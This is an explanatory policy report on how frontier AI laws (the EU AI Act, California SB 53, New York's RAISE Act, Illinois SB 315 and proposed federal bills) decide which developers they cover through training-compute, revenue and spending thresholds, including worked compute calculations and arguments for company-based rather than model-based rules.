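# Who AI compute and safety thresholds cover: how rules are scoped to defined sets of developers

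## What a threshold is and whom today's laws cover

Laws on the most advanced AI models impose duties only on developers above a threshold, such as an amount of computing or a level of revenue. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its threshold by the amount of computing used to train a model. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that combine a higher computing threshold with one for company revenue. These thresholds determine which companies must publish safety plans, report accidents or submit to audits.

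Suppose that Company A and Company B release models of about equal ability. A used 1.2 × 10^26 arithmetic operations for training, while B had better methods and needed only 8 × 10^25. Under California's law, SB 53, A must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. B has no duties under SB 53, even though its model is about as capable, because the law's threshold is 10^26 operations. In the EU, where the threshold is 10^25, both companies have the same duties. Now suppose that B trains a bigger model and also crosses 10^26. If A's corporate group had $900 million in revenue last year and B's had $200 million, only A must also write and publish a safety framework under SB 53, regardless of what the two models can do.

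### Counting the work of training

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers do with decimal numbers. (FLOP/s, which looks much the same, measures the speed of a chip.) For the language models that these laws mostly concern, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

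training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it reads during training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make a prediction. The training program uses about four more to work backwards through the model and find how each parameter should change.

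Meta reported that the largest of its Llama 3.1 models, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of California's. A model of the same size would reach the EU threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens and California's after about 41 trillion.

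The formula is approximate and leaves out some smaller computations. If a model sends each token through only part of the network, only the parameters in use count, so a model with 600 billion parameters that uses 40 billion per token goes into the formula as 40 billion. The formula covers only the initial training on text, while the American statutes also count the developer's later training of the same model. The two legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart, so an error of 10 or 20 percent will seldom change which thresholds a model crosses unless the model is close to one. A bigger problem is that outsiders can do this calculation only when the developer discloses both numbers.

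### The parts of a scoping rule

A rule that covers only some developers has to specify what it measures, where the threshold is, what kind of thing it applies to, who is exempt for other reasons, what duties follow, and who can change any of this. California's SB 53 is one example. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations. A general-purpose model above that threshold is a "frontier model", and anyone who has trained one, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer with annual gross revenues above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties. Only the legislature can change these thresholds, and the state's Department of Technology advises it each year.

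The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. This spending test would have covered some companies that a revenue test mostly misses. A young laboratory with rich investors, for example, can spend a great deal before it sells anything, so it would have been covered while escaping most requirements that depend on revenue.

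Whom a rule covers depends on whether its threshold applies to a model, a company or a state, as well as on the number. The EU's threshold applies to each model, so a provider with five models, one of them above the threshold, has the heavier duties for that one only. Under the American laws, coverage depends first on the model and then on the company behind it, including its affiliates. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines an affiliate by control, so a conglomerate's revenue counts in the test for a small laboratory it controls. If the conglomerate holds a minority stake without control, only the laboratory's own revenue counts.

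New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts accredited New York colleges and universities for their academic research. Its definition of a "person" covers companies, individuals and nongovernmental bodies, so it excludes government agencies.

All four laws use their lines as trigger thresholds, so a developer that crosses the line takes on duties but may continue development. A cap is a line that a developer may not cross, or may not cross until it meets some condition. None of the four laws limits the size of model that anyone may train. New York's 2025 bill would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that ban depended on risk rather than computing, and the amended act does not contain it. The amended act does bar large frontier developers from developing,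 deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. On its face that is a conditional ban, but a company meets the condition by filing a form and paying its share of the regulator's costs, rather than by obtaining a licence that an official could refuse on safety grounds. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, on top of any other liability.

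A rule can set criteria, so that anyone who meets them is covered from that moment, or it can name the members of the group it covers. New York's exemptions use both methods. The colleges are exempt as a class, and Empire AI, a research consortium in the state, is exempt by name. Criteria can cover companies that nobody had in mind when the law passed, while a list leaves no doubt about who is on it but needs someone to keep it up to date.

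### The four laws

The table gives the rules in force or enacted as of November 2026.

| Law | Who is in scope | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes this above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission may designate others under Annex XIII; a provider may contest the presumption | Evaluate and stress-test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model against theft and attack | August 2, 2025; August 2, 2027 for models on the market before that date |
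| California SB 53 | Frontier developers: a model above 10^26 operations. Large frontier developers: also group revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year | All: transparency report; incident reports within 15 days. Large: published safety framework; regular summaries of risk from internal use | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same two classes, for models with a link to New York | All: transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours. Large: framework; internal-use summaries; registration and a share of the regulator's costs | January 1, 2027 |
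| Illinois SB 315 | The same two classes | All: transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours. Large: framework; registration; yearly independent audit | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |

The EU's rule differs from the others by treating compute as evidence of a model's capabilities. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model is classed as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities, and Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets this threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics, and the Commission may accept or reject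 the argument.

The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of models above it, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and reach in the EU market. The Annex presumes a high impact on that market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users. After six months, the provider of a designated model may ask the Commission to reassess the designation.

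The EU presumption does not depend on revenue, so a startup with a model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP and almost no sales falls under it just as a large company would. In Europe, every provider of a general-purpose model, even one below the 10^25 line, must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. The line separates these basic duties from the heavier ones in the table. Under SB 53, a developer whose models all stay under 10^26 FLOP has no duties.

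Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three American laws as sharing one core template. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the Illinois act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, uses the same figure of 10^26 operations. The act is also the first law in the country to require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers. All three laws use the $500 million figure, though California's drafters had started at $100 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

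New York's definition of a frontier developer applies before a finished model exists. It covers anyone who has trained a frontier model "or initiated the training of" one, and who has used or intends to use computing power above the threshold. A large company that starts a run it expects to end at 2 × 10^26 therefore needs a framework and a disclosure statement while the run is still going, even if it never releases the model. This fits the law's purpose, because several of the risks it addresses come from internal use.

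The same definition excludes most of the AI industry. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. This is true even of a bank with $50 billion in revenue. Fine-tuning, which means training someone else's finished model a little further, is less clear, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises companies that do it to check their position. Read literally, the definition covers only those who have themselves used, or intend to use, computing power above the threshold, so a company that adds a small amount of training to another firm's frontier model should fall outside it. No court has confirmed this reading, because the act is not yet in force.

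For developers above the compute line, revenue determines which duties apply. From January, a laboratory with a model at 1.2 × 10^26 operations and $60 million in sales must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model it deploys in New York, including details such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which under the act involves more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It does not have to write a safety framework, register, or send the state summaries of the risks of using its models internally. If its group's revenue exceeds $500 million in 2027, it will have to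 do all three in 2028.

Smaller developers also face weaker enforcement. New York's main penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, apply when a large frontier developer fails to publish or report what the law requires, or to follow its own framework. The Illinois act's civil penalties likewise apply to large frontier developers, according to a summary in the National Law Review. The laboratory with $60 million in sales would break New York's law by hiding an incident, but it would not be liable for those penalties.

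Press accounts tend to omit one of the two tests. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) describes the covered class as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a test that would by itself cover most large retailers. It also calls New York's 72-hour deadline the shortest of the three states', but Illinois's is also 72 hours. The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and large developers must have a disclosure statement on file from that day, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

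### Which companies are known to be inside

New York will be the first of the three states to have a public register. On November 10, 2026 it opened a portal where large frontier developers must register by January 1, 2027. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, runs it. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) and Chip Dispatch both name OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that will have to register. Both draw on TechCrunch's reporting, so they are not independent confirmations, but there is little reason to doubt the claim for either company. Google, Meta and xAI very probably qualify as well, judging by the scale of their businesses and computing, though neither account names them.

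The uncertainty arises because each developer decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. National Law Review recommends that a company write a "coverage memorandum" recording its computing assumptions, its affiliates' revenue and any exemption it relies on, but such a document would normally stay in the company's files. The transparency report will not show outsiders whether a developer is covered, because New York does not require it to include total training compute. Outsiders can check a listed company's revenue in its accounts, but they have to estimate compute, and without published parameter and token counts the estimate may be off by much more than the formula's own error.

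DIGIT must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. Coverage does not depend on filing, so the list will show which companies accept that the law applies to them. It will leave out frontier developers below the revenue line, since they do not have to register. Registered companies may have a reason to notice who is missing, because the act divides the cost of running the regime pro rata among the large frontier developers. California's law has no register, so the best public sign that a developer considers itself covered is a published framework that cites SB 53, though a developer may publish a framework without being required to.

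In Europe, the AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk. For a model that is not on such a list, outsiders can usually establish at most that the presumption of systemic risk applies. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has a public training compute figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is high enough to trigger the presumption. Meta could try to rebut it. Because the model was on the market before August 2025, the compliance deadline is August 2, 2027. The same model is below the California and New York thresholds, unless Meta has since used another 6.2 × 10^25 operations to train it further. Meta may still be a large frontier developer in both states because of a different model.

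## The case for a training-compute line

All four laws begin with a count of the arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is not a measure of what the model can do. Most defenders of this measure agree that it is crude, but they argue that a regulator must decide which models to examine before anyone has examined them, and that no better measure is available as early or as cheaply. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes this case at length. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, makes it for lawyers and reaches much the same conclusions. Lennart Heim co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no author in common.

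### Why defenders count operations

The argument starts from scaling laws, the patterns researchers have found between the compute used to train a model and its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. More compute tends to lower loss, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler give two reasons why more capable models can pose more risk. One is misuse, since a model that is good at finding flaws in software can help an attacker as well as a defender. The other is that people use capable models more widely and depend on them more, so a failure does more damage. The connection between compute and risk weakens at each step, and Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm.

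They also accept that some other measures follow risk more closely, including direct tests of what a model can do. The difficulty is that a test needs a model to run on, and nobody can count a model's users until it has some. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for this:

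training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second, and the Commission assumes in one of its examples that training achieves half of that. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 26,000 chips working for 90 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $112 million. Providers have to plan spending of that size, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main pretraining run begins.

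The cost of reaching the line also keeps small developers outside the rules without a list of exempt organisations. Pistillo and colleagues stress this advantage for small companies, universities and individual researchers. It weakens as computing gets cheaper, because the line stays at the same number of operations. When State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, an earlier California bill, in February 2024, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The version that the legislature passed addressed falling prices by also requiring the computing to have cost more than $100 million, which would have excluded anyone who later reached 10^26 for less. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

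Both papers also list outside checking as an advantage. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can confirm a compute total without seeing the customer's code or data. Regulators have made little use of this so far. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had set up an independent technical check on the figures developers report. Regulators could use billing records today, but each cloud company sees only its own customers, and the records do not cover a developer's own data centres.

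Heim and Koessler also consider a compute line hard to evade. A developer that stays below it by using less computing will generally get a weaker, and so less risky, model. They treat better algorithms, which give more capability for the same computing, as gradual progress in the field rather than as evasion. This reasoning holds only if the official count includes all the computing that makes a model more capable. If some of it goes uncounted, a developer can stay below the line by shifting work to uncounted computing, while losing little capability.

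### A filter before the tests

Neither paper proposes that the compute count alone should determine which safeguards a model needs. Heim and Koessler call it an "initial filter". A developer that crosses the line would notify the regulator and have its model evaluated, and the results would inform the choice of safeguards. Heim and Koessler would let a regulator require some precautions as soon as a developer crosses the line, provided the developer can drop them later if they prove unnecessary.

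Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which appeared shortly after Newsom's veto, describes how such a filter could work over successive generations of models. A regulator would set the line between the compute used for GPT-4 and the compute expected for GPT-5. Developers would test every model above the line for abilities such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon. If they found nothing dangerous in that generation, the regulator would raise the line and wait for the next generation. Only a handful of the largest companies would have to run tests at any one time.

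Newsom had asked whether regulation should depend on cost and computing, or whether officials should evaluate a system's actual risks. Transformer replies that someone still has to choose which systems to evaluate. Without a filter, every new model would need expensive tests, including thousands that could not plausibly help with a weapon, and startups would suffer most. This is a good argument for having a filter, but a weaker one for basing it on compute. Transformer objects that alternatives such as user numbers or money spent track performance less closely, and that many can be measured only after release. The second objection does not apply to training spending, which a developer can budget as early as it can count operations.

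The United States was the first to put a compute line into effect. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to notify the government of current and planned training, report how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order also required reports on very large computing clusters, defined in part by a speed of 10^20 operations per second, which at full use would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. All three state laws later used the same 10^26 figure.

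Heim and Koessler judged that the executive order and the EU's AI Act both used compute mostly as they recommend. The AI Act presumes that a model above its compute threshold is covered, but the provider can use benchmark results, or forecasts of them, to argue that the model is too weak to be covered. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider keeps all its duties while the Commission considers the argument, and good safeguards are not grounds for exempting a dangerous model.

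The Commission uses a much lower line, 10^23 operations, to help decide whether a model is "general-purpose". It gives examples of models that exceed this line but are not considered general-purpose, including one trained with 10^24 operations that can do little besides transcribe speech.

The American state laws have no comparable exemption, so a model trained with more than 10^26 operations remains a frontier model however poorly it performs. These laws also leave much of the second stage to the companies, since each large developer writes the safety framework it must follow.

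The filter's supporters disagree more about whether to raise or lower the line than about its purpose. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because reaching a given level of danger takes less computing each year. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it, such as evidence that the models already covered are fairly harmless. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended raising the EU's line to 10^26, according to Ansari. Transformer leaves the long-term question open.

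### What goes into the count

The compute used in a single training run is easy to count. But developers also abandon runs, generate synthetic text, train on the outputs of stronger models, and continue training after the main run. Someone has to decide which of this compute counts toward the model's total.

Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute. Scaling laws describe pretraining compute, so Heim and Koessler see no evidence on which to base a threshold that includes later work. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. Developers also fine-tune a model many times, so counting that compute would mean measuring again each time. Their rule was acceptable because it left out little compute, even though they cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining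 can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts pretraining at 90 to 99 percent of training compute when legislators drafted the AI Act. The share outside pretraining has since grown, as developers have come to rely heavily on artificial data and on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Epoch notes that these methods can use a great deal of compute and that regulatory frameworks often fail to count it. A rule written today that counted only pretraining would leave out training that makes models better at reasoning.

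The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published its own principles for counting training compute. Its *Issue Brief* excludes versions and branches that a developer discards, on the grounds that nothing from them goes directly into the final model. It also excludes recomputation, in which the training program repeats some calculations because storing the results would take too much memory. It weights all counted operations equally, regardless of numerical precision.

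The European Commission, the regulator, agrees with the industry body on all of these points. Its general rule is that providers should count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. It excludes safety testing, experiments whose only contribution is what the staff learned from them, and the training of reward models, which are separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

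The largest addition in the Commission's rule concerns synthetic data, which is training material generated by a model. If the data are not public, the provider must count the compute used to produce them, including any samples it discarded. In the guidelines' example, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten. The Forum's principles do not address synthetic data.

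Leaving out failed experiments makes sense because two laboratories may release identical models after very different amounts of trial and error, and a line meant to track capability should treat those models alike. The drawback is that the count omits most of a laboratory's computing, a point that Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* makes about the leading developers. The paper adds that a competitor who learns what worked could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. A latecomer's model may therefore have a low count because other companies paid for the experiments.

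The permitted errors also differ. The Forum accepts shortcuts that change the total by less than 5 percent. The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes to be accurate within 30 percent, because providers often have to estimate before training ends. Heim and Koessler do not think such details matter much, since the compute of the largest runs was growing about fourfold each year. At that pace, a 30 percent error equals a little over two months of growth. They are right about the industry as a whole, but a company whose model is close to the threshold may gain or lose a set of legal duties because of such an error.

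### One model on both sides of the line

Suppose a company pretrains a model with 300 billion parameters on 45 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that takes 8.1 × 10^25 operations. Two trillion of the tokens are synthetic. An older model with 500 billion parameters, the teacher, wrote eight trillion tokens, and the company kept the best quarter. At about two operations per parameter for each token, the teacher used 0.8 × 10^25 operations to write all eight trillion. The company then uses 1.3 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. It has also abandoned an earlier run that used 1.5 × 10^25.

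The table counts this model's training compute in three ways. California's SB 53 counts the original training run together with the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The last column uses the Commission's counting method but not the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower.

| Work | Operations (× 10^25) | Heim and Koessler | SB 53 | European Commission |
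|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8.1 | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 1.3 | Left out | Counted | Counted |
| Synthetic text that the company kept | 0.2 | Left out | Unclear | Counted, unless public |
| Synthetic text that it discarded | 0.6 | Left out | Unclear | Counted, unless public |
| Abandoned run | 1.5 | Left out | Probably left out | Left out |
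| Training the reward model | 0.2 | Left out | Probably left out | Left out |
| Training the teacher | 6.0 | Left out | Probably left out | Left out |
| **Total** | | **8.1** | **9.4, or 10.2 with synthetic text** | **10.2** |

Whether the model crosses California's line depends on whether the synthetic text that the company discarded counts. The total is 9.6 × 10^25 if only the text it kept counts, which is below the line, and 10.2 × 10^25 if all of it counts, which is above. Whether SB 53 counts the writing of training text at all depends on what a court would take "training" to include. If everything in the table counted, the total would be 17.9 × 10^25, well above the line.

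The margins of error are larger than the difference in dispute. Under the Commission's 30 percent margin, a developer whose true total is 10.2 × 10^25 could report 7.9 × 10^25 in good faith. Even the Forum's 5 percent margin could bring the reported figure below the line. A statute that attaches duties to a single number needs either a tighter margin or a rule for totals that fall within the margin of that number.

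Each method also leaves a different gap. Under a pretraining-only rule, a developer can shorten pretraining and shift compute to reinforcement learning. The Commission closes that gap but exempts compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since no one can reliably tell such data apart from other public text. A developer could therefore publish its synthetic data to exclude the compute used to make them, though this would also give the data to its rivals.

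Another problem is that, under the Frontier Model Forum's principles, models that a company has trained separately and never together count as separate models, even if they work as parts of one product. Three specialised models trained with 6 × 10^25 operations each would stay below California's line, although the product built from them took 18 × 10^25 in total.

### When someone else modifies the model

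In the EU, further training by the original provider counts as part of the same model's life, even after release. The provider has to keep counting compute, because the model can cross the line months later. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats another company that further trains the model as the provider of the modified version, with a provider's duties, if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too.

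A company that modifies Llama 3.1 405B would become the provider only if the modification used about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the EU's line for a whole new model. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach this level and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. It uses a fraction because training on a given amount of extra text takes more compute on a large model than on a small one, so a fixed number would treat the same change differently depending on the model's size. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a modifier that becomes a provider has to document only the modification.

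If the modifier does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the limit for models with systemic risk is instead a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. If a model was trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and its developer published that figure, a modifier could add up to 10^26 operations without becoming the provider, which is thirty times the limit that applies when the figure is unknown. Companies that build on other firms' models thus have a reason to prefer developers that disclose their compute.

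SB 1047 would have covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. Because that amount of compute is fixed, it catches relatively smaller changes as the original models grow. For an original model just above 10^26, it is close to the EU's one-third threshold. For an original at 5 × 10^26, SB 1047 would have applied after an addition of 6 percent, while the EU's rule would apply only once the addition passed 1.7 × 10^26.

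SB 53 has no equivalent clause for outside modifiers. The EU's rule also has a gap, because it applies to each modifier separately. Three companies in turn could each add 30 percent to the training compute of the model they received, which would more than double the original compute without any of them passing the one-third threshold. But the guidelines are not binding, and the one-third figure is only an indication of a significant change, so the Commission could still treat the last company as a provider.

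### When a model learns from a stronger one

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is harder for a compute line to handle. The student model can gain abilities that would have taken far more compute to develop from scratch. Counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total would put every student of a frontier model above the line, including very small ones. The European Commission does not count the teacher's training. Its rule on synthetic data should still count the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, unless those answers are public, but this is usually a small fraction of the compute used to train the teacher. A student that used 2 × 10^24 operations in all would be well below the EU's line even if its teacher had used a hundred times as much. The Commission could cover it only by designating it individually.

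The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 instead treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. Because of the bill's $100 million spending test, the clause would mainly have covered the smaller models that big laboratories make from their own largest ones. An outside firm that spent $6 million to distil a competitor's model would have had no duties.

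The outside firm still has no duties under the amended act, because both of the act's classes of developer depend on the 10^26-operation line. A large laboratory remains covered because of its biggest model, but a model it distils using fewer than 10^26 operations would not count as a frontier model or need its own transparency report.

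## The case for covering companies rather than models

A large AI company can distil small models that fall below every compute threshold, even though the same staff build them, secure them and decide how to use them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan propose to avoid this problem by regulating the company itself. A company would come under the rules once it spent enough on AI research, and its duties would then cover all its risky activities, whatever the size of the models involved.

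### Risks that do not come from one model

Some of the failures that worry Ball and Ramakrishnan have little to do with a model's properties, so a rule about models would not cover them. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal checks meant to prevent such sabotage.

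Other risks arise when a developer combines models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company that has a very capable autonomous agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model with that knowledge. The two could be very dangerous together even if neither is alone. Hundreds of small models working in parallel might also be as dangerous as one large model, though each took little computing to train. A company might also use a model internally, for example to trade on financial markets, and the danger would then depend partly on the staff and software around it.

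American law regulates drugs mainly product by product, while many rules for banks depend on the size of the institution. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this difference makes sense. Little that happens at a drug company can make a drug more dangerous once it has shipped, whereas a failure in a bank's processes can quickly make a safe product risky. AI developers are like banks because they keep changing their systems after release and must keep defending them against attackers.

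In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers to compare frontier models to products such as cars, aeroplanes and drugs. He would require qualified outsiders to test every model above a compute threshold, and let the government block those with unacceptable risks. Rules for models and rules for companies each suit some dangers better than others. Testing a model can show whether it would help someone make a biological weapon, but not whether the company vets its staff well. A law can require both kinds of check, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a company-based law to include some duties about models.

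Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument so far mainly supports broad duties and does not settle which developers the law should cover. They acknowledge this when they discuss a law that would govern a company's whole conduct once it had trained a single model above 10^26 operations. SB 53 already does this in part, since a large developer that crosses its compute threshold must report on risks from internal use. The case for replacing the compute threshold with a spending threshold needs further arguments.

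### A billion dollars of research

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a spending trigger that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered research means work on models that learn from broad data and are meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person, or better. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and a legislature could instead count only spending on computing.

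They prefer this trigger partly because a compute threshold can go out of date quickly. In September 2024, about two weeks before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released the first version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. A law based on OpenAI's research budget would have applied to both models.

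Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect training compute to become harder to define. If a model keeps learning after release, a legislature must decide whether all the computing its users consume counts as training. If a covered model helps invent a more efficient design, someone must decide whether to cover a new model that uses the design but stays below the compute threshold. A threshold based on a company's research budget avoids these questions. It is also easier for legislators without technical training to understand, and the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do.

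A high spending threshold would exempt start-ups and let a small staff of officials concentrate on the five to ten American firms that Ball and Ramakrishnan place at the frontier. It would also simplify reporting. A law that requires a report with each new model has to define "new", which is difficult because developers constantly adjust and combine their models. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in its systems, and report separately whenever it made a decision that seriously raised the risk.

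They reject two other triggers. If a law applied only to models with demonstrated dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties. A law that applied to particular uses of AI could reach far too many people. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affected access to jobs or services. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed both documents, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement.

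A spending threshold also creates counting problems. Suppose a company buys a data centre for $4 billion and uses 30 percent of it for research and the rest to serve customers. If the whole purchase counts at once, the research share is $1.2 billion, which puts the company over the threshold. If the company spreads the cost over five years, as an accountant might, the share is $240 million a year. The sample wording does not specify which figure to use. Auditors are more familiar with this question than with the definition of training compute, but the answer matters just as much to a company near the threshold.

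Ball and Ramakrishnan take the objection that a spending threshold will miss dangerous developers more seriously. If it becomes cheap to build a model that can help with a biological weapon, many such models will come from companies that spend far less than $1 billion. Three weeks earlier, the expert group advising California's governor had also doubted that tests of a developer's size suit this industry. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. For other developers, they admit they have no very good answer beyond heavy investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

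### Company tests combined with compute lines

No legislature has adopted a trigger based on spending alone. The American laws and bills combine a company test with a compute threshold, and their coverage depends on whether a developer must meet both tests or only one. SB 53 requires developers to meet both a compute test and a revenue test. This covers fewer companies than the compute test alone, and it still leaves out any company below the compute threshold, however rich it is.

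Anthropic first proposed purely financial criteria. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, the company suggested covering developers with annual revenue of around $100 million, or with research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year. In its June 2026 Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) added a compute threshold and raised the revenue threshold. The framework would cover developers that have a model trained with more than 10^25 operations and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that a capability threshold may make sense later, if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

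A company that spends $1 billion a year on general-purpose models will nearly always have crossed the compute line in this formula. At the rental price and chip speed used earlier for a run of 10^26 operations, a run of 10^25 costs about $11 million, or roughly 1 percent of the $1 billion research line. The compute line mainly excludes firms that earn a great deal from AI products but build them on other companies' models.

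In autumn 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft bill, the AEGIS Act, to a few congressional offices. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as a legislative version of the framework's ideas and gives the framework's figures for who would be covered. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, objected that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

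A rival bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports |
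| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also a published safety framework, a yearly independent audit and registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

The financial figures are totals for the developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months, so the middle tier's $1 billion averages about $333 million a year, a third of the research threshold in Anthropic's framework. The $50 million in revenue averages less than $17 million a year. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online commentary on the bill, estimates that the top tier would contain roughly five companies.

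### Three developers under each formula

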